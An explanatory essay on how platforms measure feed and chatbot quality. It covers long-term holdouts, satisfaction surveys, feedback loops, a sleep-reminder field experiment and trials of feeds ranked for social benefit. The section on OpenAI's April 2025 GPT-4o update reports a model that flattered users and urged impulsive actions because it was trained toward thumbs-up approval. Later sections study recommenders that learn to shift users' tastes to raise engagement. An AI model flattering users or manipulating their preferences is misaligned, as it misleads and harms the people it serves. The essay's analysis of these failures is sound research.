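A longer test can also show a larger commercial advantage for ranking a feed by engagement. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, the time they spent fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a separate 2020 experiment, a feed of this kind reduced time spent on Facebook by an average of 20% over three months.

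Both companies also judged the long-run results by activity. This works for a value such as honest headlines, which eventually make people more willing to come back. But if a value makes people use an app less, for example by helping them stop when they want to, it will look harmful in a holdout that measures only activity, however long the holdout runs.

Holdouts are especially good at detecting small losses that accumulate. Suppose a team launches twenty changes in a year, and each lowers the average survey rating by 0.2%, too little for any single launch test to detect. Together they lower it by about 4%, and comparing users who received the changes with users who received none of them could reveal that drop. However, the company has to maintain an old version of the product for months to make this comparison. The comparison also misses part of the effect of creators' reactions, as Facebook's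 2018 survey on well-being did.

### Asking users, and predicting their answers

Surveys give a company a metric that does not come from behavior. The platform asks a small random sample of users about a particular item. Random sampling is valuable because a minority of users produces most of the likes and comments, and because people who want to promote or bury a video can't choose to be surveyed.

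YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, then asks the reason for a very low or high rating. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". If two people each watch a video for half an hour, and one gives it five stars while the other gives it two, the video has an hour of watch time but only half an hour of valued watchtime. The company sends out millions of surveys a month, according to Social Media Today, but they cover only a small fraction of viewing. A model predicts the missing answers, and engineers check its predictions against real answers kept out of its training data.

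Cunningham and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.2, which means that such predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in what people say. That is a serious weakness in ranking two posts for one person. But a launch test compares averages over very large groups, so random errors mostly cancel out and even a weak model can detect a difference.

Systematic errors in the model's predictions do not cancel out. Suppose the model has learned that people usually give high ratings to videos they watch to the end. If a change to the feed keeps people watching videos they regret, the model will predict that satisfaction has gone up. Real answers from both groups are a safer basis for the decision, although the company needs a larger test to collect enough of them. Several platforms also found that the model worked better for some subjects than for others, so a change that shifts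 the feed from cats to politics could alter the score even if satisfaction stayed the same.

Broader questions, about satisfaction with the platform or life in general, are harder to use. Most ranking changes barely affect the answers, and one Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Changes in well-being or polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A company needs about 6,300 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. An average can also hide a larger effect on some users, since a 1% change overall might be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

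One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce how often strangers send unwanted messages to teenagers, but it is much harder to show that teenagers' lives have improved. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% without affecting general well-being. This is another reason to turn a value into a specific requirement before choosing a metric for it.

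Even an accurate survey measures only what viewers think of what they watched, so the harm that a satisfied viewer may do to other people needs a separate metric. Red Ice TV, a YouTube channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos when Bergen and Shaw wrote about it. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told them that a "responsibility" score based on viewers' feedback would wrongly assume that extremist content displeases its audience. YouTube later made much the same point about people who are very satisfied with flat-Earth videos. For news and information, it also uses ratings by trained human evaluators, which can overrule the satisfaction measures.

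### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of chatbots also rely on launch tests and user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the update passed its tests.

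In the last part of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior much as the weights in a ranking formula shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

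A new signal can weaken the influence of an old one. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins if only the primary signal counts. If the thumbs signal is added with a weight above 0.5, the flattering answer wins, even though the primary signal hasn't changed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to the model's memory and the use of fresher data may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

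The combined update then went through review, where it did well on standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, although they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, the A/B test could confirm that the training had worked, but it was badly suited to showing that users' approval was the wrong thing to pursue.

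OpenAI had no launch metric for flattery. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not turned the rule or the research into a test that a new model had to pass.

Before each launch, experienced staff at OpenAI talk with the new model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this model felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the good test results and launched it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

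The warning may have been clearer than that account suggests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that several versions reached the A/B test, and that the winner, known internally as HH, made users more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' judgment. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a suitable test was possible.

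On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would do so based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models before launch. Experts told Fortune (2025) that small fixes might help, but fully solving the problem would require larger changes to how companies develop and train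 models.

The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users called it cold and said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

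According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data behind GPT-4o's popularity. People who had worked on GPT-4o said that heavy use of these signals had barely improved its results in science or reasoning but had greatly increased daily use. The company says it has adjusted training to avoid relying too much on user feedback, and that it balances this feedback against expert review. Platformer judged that growth was increasingly taking priority. Eight US states have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

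OpenAI's spokesperson defended paying attention to whether users return, saying it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. For most people that is probably true. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied users' emotional well-being, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. Either way, their return counts as a success when the metric is daily users.

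### Value capture

Even a much better set of metrics, including a test for sycophancy, would leave a danger that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture". It happens when someone with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and "the simplified version takes over", as Nguyen puts it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, which is about a measure getting worse, because it is about people no longer caring about what the measure was supposed to track.

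In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes two friends on a European vacation who turned down the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. A person can use a step counter well by adopting a step goal, checking after a few months whether it has made them feel better, and dropping it if it hasn't. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy. In value capture, people let the proxy determine their choices and don't check whether it is helping them.

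Groups can be captured too, and they may keep describing their values in the same words. A company might sincerely say that it exists to bring people together while deciding every launch by daily active users. Facebook did something similar when it treated its "meaningful social interactions" points as a goal in their own right.

Nguyen doubts that choosing better metrics can solve the problem. Large institutions need numbers that people in different places can record in the same way, compare and add up, and such numbers leave out whatever depends on local knowledge. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support a family. A hide was smaller where the land was more fertile, so only people who knew the area could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it far more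 useful to a distant official, but nobody can tell from the acreage alone whether a family can live on the land. Managers who compare hundreds of A/B tests, like that official, rely on standard measures that leave out local knowledge.

Warnings attached to a number may not help much. The United Nations committee that produced the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report explaining how much the index oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank.

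The strongest reply is that an unmeasured value loses out to measured ones anyway. Nguyen gives a lightly fictionalized example from a campaign to defend the humanities at a university. The professors cared about creativity but had no accessible way to measure it over the years, so they settled on targets for the number and diversity of faculty. OpenAI had a written rule about honesty toward users, and its testers were uneasy about the update, but managers gave more weight to an A/B test and launched it. If they had also seen a sycophancy score, they would have found the update harder to launch.

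That reply is a convincing argument for measuring more, and Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong or that institutions should stop counting. Some collective goals, such as cutting carbon emissions, justify the loss of nuance. But the reply does not show that institutions should decide by numbers alone. OpenAI's promise to let testers' impressions block a launch gives some weight to a value that isn't measured, though the promise means little if managers make an exception whenever daily use is at stake.

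A company can also limit how much it relies on a metric. It can set a minimum standard on a sycophancy test that every model must meet, instead of rewarding teams for raising the score indefinitely. Teams then have less reason to game the test. The company can also regularly check the score against richer evidence, for example by having people read whole conversations from a model that scored well and judge whether its advice was honest. If it wasn't, the company should change the test, even if every candidate model has passed.

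## Feedback loops between the system and its users

Another weakness of metrics based on users' behavior is that the system helped to produce that behavior. If the feedback loop magnifies small differences, the feed can end up with a mix of content that neither the user nor the company chose.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a user likes cooking and travel videos equally and clicks on 10% of whatever appears from either topic. By chance, the first feed is 55% cooking, so cooking gets 55% of the clicks. To set the next feed, the system squares each topic's share of clicks and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

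$$s_{\text{next}} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

Here $s$ is cooking's share of the current feed. When $s$ is 0.55, cooking's share of the next feed is 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60%. The three feeds after that are 69%, 83% and 96% cooking, although the user still likes both topics equally.

The squaring causes this result. If the system matched the feed to the shares of clicks, cooking would stay at 55% indefinitely, and if it took square roots, the feed would drift back toward an even split. Squaring is a crude model of real recommenders, which show the items with the highest scores rather than a sample in proportion to the scores, so a small lead in score can become a large lead in the feed.

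The loop can even favor the topic the user likes less. If the user clicks on 11% of travel videos and 10% of cooking videos, cooking's share still grows from 55% to 94% after eight rounds. Anyone who looked only at the number of clicks would conclude that the user prefers cooking.

In this example, the only fault is in the data, which come from a feed the system selected itself. On a real platform, users' tastes may also change, since someone who watches cooking videos for months may come to prefer them. Travel filmmakers who lose their audience may give up or switch to cooking videos, much as publishers and political parties changed their posts after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings have a similar loop, since people can rate only the answers they get.

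A platform could start to separate these effects by showing the user an even mix of travel and cooking videos for a while. If the user clicks equally on both topics, the earlier data were misleading. If they now prefer cooking, their tastes have probably changed. And if the platform can no longer find enough good travel videos to fill half the feed, creators have adapted, and correcting the ranking will not quickly bring those videos back.

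### Simulations of diversity

Researchers outside a company rarely get the data to follow a real feedback loop for years, so they often simulate one. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates two years of shopping from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. For each purchase, a simulated customer either picked from a list of 20 recommended product types or chose independently, mostly among popular products and things they had bought before. The researchers varied how often customers followed the recommendations, from never to always, and retrained the recommender every month.

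They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across products and approaches 1 when a few products account for nearly all of them. At the end of the two years, customers who always followed the recommendations had more varied purchases than those who never did. Their average Gini coefficient was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the algorithm. But with most algorithms, customers as a group concentrated their purchases on fewer products.

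The choice of algorithm made a big difference. LightGCN came to recommend only the 20 most popular products, and the overlap between customers' purchases rose by up to 110%. With NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm tested, the overlap fell by up to 33%, and diversity across the whole group ended up about where it would have been without recommendations.

Four months later, largely the same team seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about individuals. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), they simulated Amazon customers again and added listeners from the music service Last.fm. People who relied more on recommendations still generally finished with more varied consumption, but individual diversity fell over time at every level of reliance.

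The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. In an invented example, people who ignore recommendations go from a Gini coefficient of 0.30 to 0.50, while people who follow them go from 0.20 to 0.40. Those who follow recommendations finish with more variety than those who don't, but less than they started with. The 2025 paper compared the groups at the end, and the 2026 paper also compared each group with its own past.

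Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline in diversity over time to the feedback loop, but their own results make this doubtful. Diversity also fell when simulated people ignored the recommendations completely. One possible cause is the rule for independent choices, which drew 40% of a person's options from the products they had already bought most. The measure may also contribute because it covers only products a person has bought. Someone who has bought ten products once each scores 0, as does someone who has bought only coffee. As repeat purchases build up unevenly, the score tends to rise, indicating less diversity, with or without a recommender.

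The evidence on concentration across the whole group is stronger, because that outcome did depend on the recommendations. On the Amazon data, one algorithm raised the group's Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. When reliance on that algorithm rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. On Last.fm the changes were much smaller, and the most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it, so a feedback loop need not make everyone's tastes converge.

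### A field experiment with sleep reminders

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a feedback loop among real users rather than simulated shoppers, who follow rules that researchers wrote. The users are on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million users a day. A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, and their daily feed contains about 400 videos.

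In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, until each had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the ordinary ranking.

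The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, the group with the bonus used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of this group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93%. Such a large response to one video of less than thirty seconds is a good reason to run a second experiment.

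The effect also outlasted the campaign. Overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues explain this as "forced exploration". They argue that before the campaign, the ranker underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity videos, so it showed them few and collected little evidence that could correct the estimate. The bonus put a celebrity in front of these users, and their responses became new training data. At its next update, the ranker moved their feeds toward similar entertainment, which kept them watching after the bonus ended.

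The feeds changed in a way that fits this account. Games made up 3.9% of recommendations in the ordinary feeds. Their share in the changed feeds was about 3.9% higher in relative terms, both during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it. Anime and sports also gained, while books and cars lost. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign.

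Other details fit this explanation less well. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than the shares of games or astrology videos. The explanation predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the ranker had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. And if people prefer games late at night, staying up later could have changed their feeds, rather than their feeds keeping them up later.

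After the reminders, people became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, which Luo and colleagues attribute to better choices within each category. If the reminders had also worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been concentrated in celebrity-related videos. Luo and colleagues concede that the celebrities might have strengthened people's attachment to the app as a whole. But time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranker does not control, did not rise, and this is some evidence against that explanation.

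The data include what appeared in people's feeds and what they watched, but not the model's estimates of each person before and after. The platform could have settled much of the question by showing a third group the reminders but leaving their responses out of the training data. If their late-night use had risen just as much, the ranker's learning could not have been the main cause. A reminder without a celebrity would have been another useful comparison. The study also did not measure sleep or well-being, so it is unclear how much the extra viewing hurt anyone.

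If the explanation is right, the campaign failed because it did not change the ranking objective. The platform still weighted predicted viewing time, likes and shares according to its business goals, so when responses to the reminders entered the training data, the ranker learned from them how to increase engagement. A team that wanted people to go to bed would have had to give that aim some weight in the objective, or at least keep those responses out of training.

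### Exploring, and correcting for what was shown

Deliberate exploration, which means showing people some items that the ranking would not have chosen, can help users as well as the system. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn their own preferences through experience, and finds that they need varied exposure to learn them. Someone who hears only fast electronic music, however much of it, cannot tell whether they like the speed or the synthesizers. A slow electronic song would help them find out.

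Exploration is not enough if the system still misinterprets the results. If the cooking and travel feed reserves 20% of its places for an even mix of the two topics and fills the rest by the squaring rule, cooking's share grows more slowly but still climbs to about 89% before leveling off. The even mix limits how narrow the feed can get, but the rule still counts cooking's extra exposure as extra popularity.

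To fix this, engineers can divide each topic's clicks by the number of times it appeared, which is a simple version of the correction for selective logs. If 550 cooking videos get 55 clicks and 450 travel videos get 45, both topics have a click rate of 10%. The system then squares these equal rates and gives each topic half of the next feed.

Neither remedy deals with tastes that have really changed. If months of cooking videos have made the user prefer cooking, the system will correctly estimate that preference and act on it. Better information also doesn't necessarily serve the user's interests. By Luo and colleagues' explanation, the sleep reminders were successful exploration, and the ranker used what it learned to keep people awake.

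### Keeping the system from changing its users

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over months can score higher by changing people's tastes. This training method rewards a system for the total result of a sequence of actions, so a recommendation that does badly today can still raise the total by changing what the user wants later. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives an example from music. A listener likes Band A, but fans of Band C spend the most time listening. After trying different recommendations on many users, the system may learn to steer the listener toward Band C. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) calls such behavior "user tampering".

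Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating such changes before launch and training the system to avoid them. They first train a model on past choices to predict how a person's tastes respond to a feed. They then use this model to simulate users of a new recommender, and compare the resulting tastes with two baselines. One is the user's initial tastes. The other is the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for how people change when no algorithm is steering them. The new objective, with equal weights, is

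$$\sum_t \left[ r_t(u_t) + r_t(u_0) + r_t(u_t^{\text{random}}) \right]$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the value of the item the user picks at step $t$, judged by tastes $u$. The three terms judge it by the user's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes a random feed would have produced. If the system turns a jazz fan into a betting fan and then serves betting videos, the first term is high but the other two are low.

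The researchers tested this on simulated users. The table gives the total value of the items the users picked under three recommenders.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Maximizes immediate engagement | Maximizes long-term engagement | Long-term, with the two added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

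The long-term system achieved the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that made them more predictable. Judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The added terms prevented most of this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Compared with the system that maximized immediate engagement, the loss was only about 8%.

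These users were built to be manipulable, in a simulation that rewarded shifting their tastes. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not that real feeds behave this way. The baselines are also debatable. A random feed is not a very natural environment, and penalizing a system for departing from it might keep someone from discovering music they would come to love. The researchers accept that the method will sometimes penalize harmless changes.

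Another approach gives the system no reward for changing people, instead of penalizing it for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with a robot fetching ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary robot would push them into a river to get through. This approach scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so the robot gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot may take the short path, because it did not clear the path in order to use it.

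For a recommender, the user's tastes take the place of the person on the path. The system scores each recommendation as if those tastes would develop as they do under some default, such as a random feed. It can still earn credit for serving existing tastes well, but not for making them easier to serve. This has an advantage over writing a reward for tastes, because nobody has to specify which tastes are good.

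In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, this objective slowed the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. In their example, the content that most interests a user also happens to be radicalizing, so a recommender that predicts the user's interests well will radicalize them even without an incentive to do so.

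### Asking users as they watch

A platform could also ask people from time to time what they want their feed to show. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension that does this for YouTube Shorts. If a viewer watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass might suggest a preference to avoid video games. It asks about borderline videos as they appear and periodically summarizes what the person has been watching. It then inserts and removes videos directly, and simulates viewing behavior to steer YouTube's algorithm toward the person's preferences.

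The researchers tested Compass for ten days with 15 people. Some used the full version, while the rest used a version in which they had to set preferences and start each adjustment themselves. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with the full version and 20.3% with the other. People refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times with the full version and 0.14 times with the other. Most of the comparison group never refined a preference, which suggests that companies may need to do more than put controls in a settings menu.

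The study had only fifteen participants, and ten days was too short to tell whether they would eventually ignore the questions. The feed also improved largely because of the automatic adjustments, so the study does not show how much reflection achieved by itself. Still, Compass keeps applying a user's stated preference even when their behavior conflicts with it. This addresses a weakness that the TikTok audit found in the "not interested" button, where a rejected topic could come back if the user returned to old viewing habits.

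Compass suggests preferences and then reshapes the feed to match the ones people accept. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that people often construct preferences while answering a question, so the wording and the options influence the result. A system that helps people work out what they want therefore has some influence on the preferences they form.

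### When a change in taste is manipulation

Kanwal and Tran argue that no recommender can leave preferences untouched, because tools, media and other people always help to form them. Some influence is also desirable. Schools, for example, try to make children care about fairness, and public health campaigns try to make smokers want to quit. The question is which influences are acceptable and who should decide.

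Asking users whether a system manipulates them does not settle the question, because the system can change their answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want his feed to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants them all the time. He would have called the feed manipulative before the change, but afterwards he would be grateful for it.

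Suppose a system scores each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time. The first conspiracy video scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone, and the advantage grows with every further step. Suppose instead that the system always uses his initial preferences. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up, the system will keep recommending conspiracy videos, and its score will not improve if it helps him out of those beliefs.

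These numbers don't distinguish good influence from bad. They would be the same if the system introduced Bob to opera instead of conspiracy theories, and he dreaded it at first but later adored it, which would be a welcome discovery. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They take some comfort in the fact that people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

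It may be more productive to judge how a change came about. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes looking at whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a system can act with intent without a humanlike mind if its behavior can be understood as planning for an effect on its objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident. The same paper warns against relying too heavily on covertness, which is only a proxy for manipulation. Even if users are told that a feed is trying to keep them watching, it could still exploit someone with a gambling problem.

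Incentive is probably the most useful of the four for designers because they can address it before launch. They could train one recommender on long-term engagement and another that gets no credit for engagement gained by changing users' tastes, then compare what the two show the same simulated users. If the first keeps steering them toward betting and the second does not, the company has good reason to suspect manipulation, whatever users say afterward. The comparison depends on a model of how tastes change, which would be rough for real people.

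By these criteria, the sleep campaign was probably not manipulation. The platform meant to reduce late-night use, the celebrities said openly what they wanted viewers to do, and nobody has shown that the ranker selected content to change anyone's tastes. People nevertheless spent more of the night on the app for at least two months, a problem the company would have missed if it had checked only for manipulation.

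## Field experiments with feeds ranked for social benefit

To learn what a different ranking does to people over time, researchers have to alter the feeds people use every day. Simulations and one-time viewings of a prepared feed cannot show this. Altering everyday feeds usually requires the platform's help, which is rarely available, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, a research center at New York University. Some teams have done it without that help, either by changing feeds inside the user's browser or by building their own.

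Most of these experiments took place in the United States around elections. They focused mainly on affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about supporters of their own party and about supporters of the other. The usual measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Five rankings on three platforms

The longest of the trials is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, led by Jonathan Stray. The team chose three rankings through a competition and added two of its own. Participants installed a Chrome extension that intercepted the posts Facebook, Reddit and X had selected for each person and sent those posts to the team's server. For the control group, the server returned the posts unchanged, after the same half-second delay. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and the analysis covers 9,386 people who kept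 the extension for at least a week.

The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and bold marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
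| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile ones down | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.19 |

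The first two rankings only reordered what the platform had supplied. Google's classifiers rated every post and comment for six qualities, such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and the first ranking sorted by the average, $B$. The second used

$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

where $P$ averages ratings for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and $T$ averages ratings for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. In an invented example, a well-argued but furious post has $B$ = 0.6, $P$ = 0.7 and $T$ = 0.3, while a mild question has $B$ = 0.4, $P$ = 0.1 and $T$ = 0. The first ranking puts the furious post on top. The second gives it 0.10 and the question 0.35, so the question comes first.

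The other three rankings added posts from outside the person's feed. For Challenging Stereotypes, GPT-4o searched for surprising posts, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval used bridging scores from a language model. Add News took half its posts from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left-leaning and right-leaning ones, then matched them to subjects already in the person's feed.

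Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined the thermometer with questions about having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. American polarization has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise.

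Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party and well-being did not measurably change. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among people who got extra news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting experiences and content they considered bad for the world.

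The polarization result is fairly fragile. The effect on the index is significant at the 5% level, but the effect on the thermometer gap alone is significant only at the 10% level. The team had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and the result would not be significant after a strict correction for testing that many. Among participants who did not use X before the trial, the estimated effect was about half as large and not significant. All five rankings appeared to lower polarization, which is encouraging, but they shared one control group, so an unusual control group would have pushed all five estimates in the same direction.

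It is also too early to say which ranking is best. Two of them worked when tested alone, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish Uprank Bridging from the version that also moved hostile posts down. The latter still has the most attractive results overall, because it lowered polarization without a significant loss in reported experience.

Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline in experience. The researchers suggest that people may find negative news and unwelcome ideas unpleasant, or that the new posts displaced posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. The second explanation is doubtful, because Add News removed no posts and Diverse Approval replaced many without a significant decline in experience.

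The team reports that time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, about a tenth of the time participants spent there on their computers. The increase suggests that a platform can sometimes serve a social goal without giving up engagement. These figures supposedly cover all five rankings, but they are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X is only 0.13 minutes, and Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. The result is therefore more reliable for the bridging rankings than for all five. The extension also could not track phones, so nobody knows whether people spent more time on X in total.

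### Moving hostile posts up and down

A separate trial on X provides better support for an effect on polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They used the same eight anti-democratic attitudes as Jia and colleagues, but on live feeds instead of a prepared one. A language model checked each political post for these attitudes, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

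The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, the researchers left all feeds unchanged. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut exposure to those posts by 91%. For a second group, they added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group.

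The day after the trial, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both results are significant at the 5% level, though the true effects could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice as large. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in the final survey.

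The two changes in feeling were about equal, although the cut in exposure was roughly four times as large as the increase. Adding hostile posts may therefore worsen feelings more than removing the same number improves them. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm this, and the added posts came from strangers' feeds, so they may have differed from the ones people usually saw.

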